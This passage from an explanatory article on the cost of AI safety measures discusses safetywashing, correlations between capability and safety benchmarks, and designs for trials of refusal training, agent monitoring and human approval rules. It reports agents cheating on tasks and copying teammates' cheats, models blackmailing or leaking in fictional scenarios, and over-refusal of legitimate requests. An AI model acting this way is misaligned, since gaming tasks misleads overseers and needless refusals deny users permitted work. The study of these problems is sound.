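| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

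Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

The apparent tax therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Safety and capability seem to rise together on TruthfulQA but seem opposed on WMDP, though only because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. Neither correlation shows how adding a constraint affects a given model.

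Wang and colleagues' later study, which used different benchmarks and up to 41 models, also found no single relationship between capability and safety. More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), but this correlation shrank to −0.16 among 40 models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations. Among models from the same company, the correlations between capability and safety averaged close to zero.

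The study also shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

### A test of refusal training

Researchers take one model that already follows instructions but has had no refusal training. They leave one copy unchanged, train a second on harmless examples and train a third on refusals, matching the two datasets as closely as possible. They repeat both kinds of training with at least five random seeds and at three model sizes.

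Before training starts, people who won't see the results sort the test questions into those the safety policy allows and those it forbids. Refusals of forbidden questions count towards the safety score. The capability score covers only allowed questions, with refusals reported separately from wrong answers. A set of ordinary user requests is used to measure over-refusal.

Suppose the claim is that refusal training lowers accuracy by at least one point. The claim fails if the third copy gives harmful answers to no more than, say, 5% of harmful requests, and the upper limit on its accuracy loss relative to the second copy is below one point. With d at 10%, showing this takes about 6,200 permitted questions. If the second and third copies both fall five points below the first, the claim about refusals still fails, but the fine-tuning itself reduces accuracy. Over-refusal needs its own margin,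 because a model could pass on accuracy and still refuse too many legitimate requests.

### A test of monitoring

The same agent attempts the same tasks in three arms: with a monitor that can stop it, without a monitor, and without a monitor but with the monitor's share of the compute available for longer thinking. Comparing the first and third arms shows what the developer gives up by using that compute for a monitor.

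The main outcome is the number of tasks the agent completes honestly before a deadline. The researchers also record the total compute, the delay, the cheating caught and the false alarms. Counting every passed task would be a mistake because it would give the agent credit for cheating. Suppose the unmonitored agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, ten by cheating, and the monitored agent passes 72, one by cheating. The monitored agent passes eight fewer tasks but completes one more honestly, 71 compared with 70.

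In a trial of monitoring, someone has to decide which passes were honest without relying on the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute estimated the number of cases this model missed by checking it against cases that people had identified by hand. The report treats the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds. A trial of monitoring could check its monitor in the same way, and could include tasks with planted loopholes.

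The claim that monitoring reduces honest completions by at least three points is refuted if the upper limit on the loss, compared with the agent that got the extra compute, is below three points. Agents are erratic, so d, the share of tasks on which the two agents' results differ, may be 20% or more. At 20%, the test needs about 1,370 tasks. With 100 tasks, it could rule out only losses of about 11 points or more.

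This trial doesn't cover a developer's decision to avoid training on the chain of thought or to run a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning. Those choices change the agent itself, so testing them requires training separate models and comparing them at matched capability.

### A test of human oversight

In a trial of approval rules, a company would randomly assign agent tasks to one of three levels: no approval, approval for risky actions only, or approval for every action. Without random assignment, managers would probably give the most oversight to the hardest and riskiest tasks, which take longer anyway. Each reviewer should work at both levels that require approval, so that differences between reviewers aren't mistaken for effects of the rules. The trial should run on a copy of the company's systems, where an unapproved mistake does no real harm.

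Experiments of this kind can be run on a large scale. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Some changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, from "accepted" to "rejected". Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

In Vaid's results, agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had seen an empty record. If agents at different levels of approval can read each other's work, cheating that starts where nobody checks will spread to the other groups and make oversight look less effective than it is. The company should therefore keep the groups apart and, if agents work in teams, assign each team as a whole to one level of approval.

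The company measures the correct work finished per day and the hours reviewers spend. It also plants the same number of harmful actions at each level and counts how many the reviewers stop and how many harmless actions they block by mistake.

Suppose the claim is that requiring approval for risky actions reduces agents' output by at least 5%. A trial would refute this if agents under the requirement finished more than 95% as much correct work as agents without it, even at the lower limit of the estimate, while reviewers stopped at least 90% of the planted risky actions. If output holds up but reviewers stop almost nothing, the trial has only shown that ineffective review barely reduces output. The trial should last for weeks, long enough to reveal whether reviewers start approving requests automatically.
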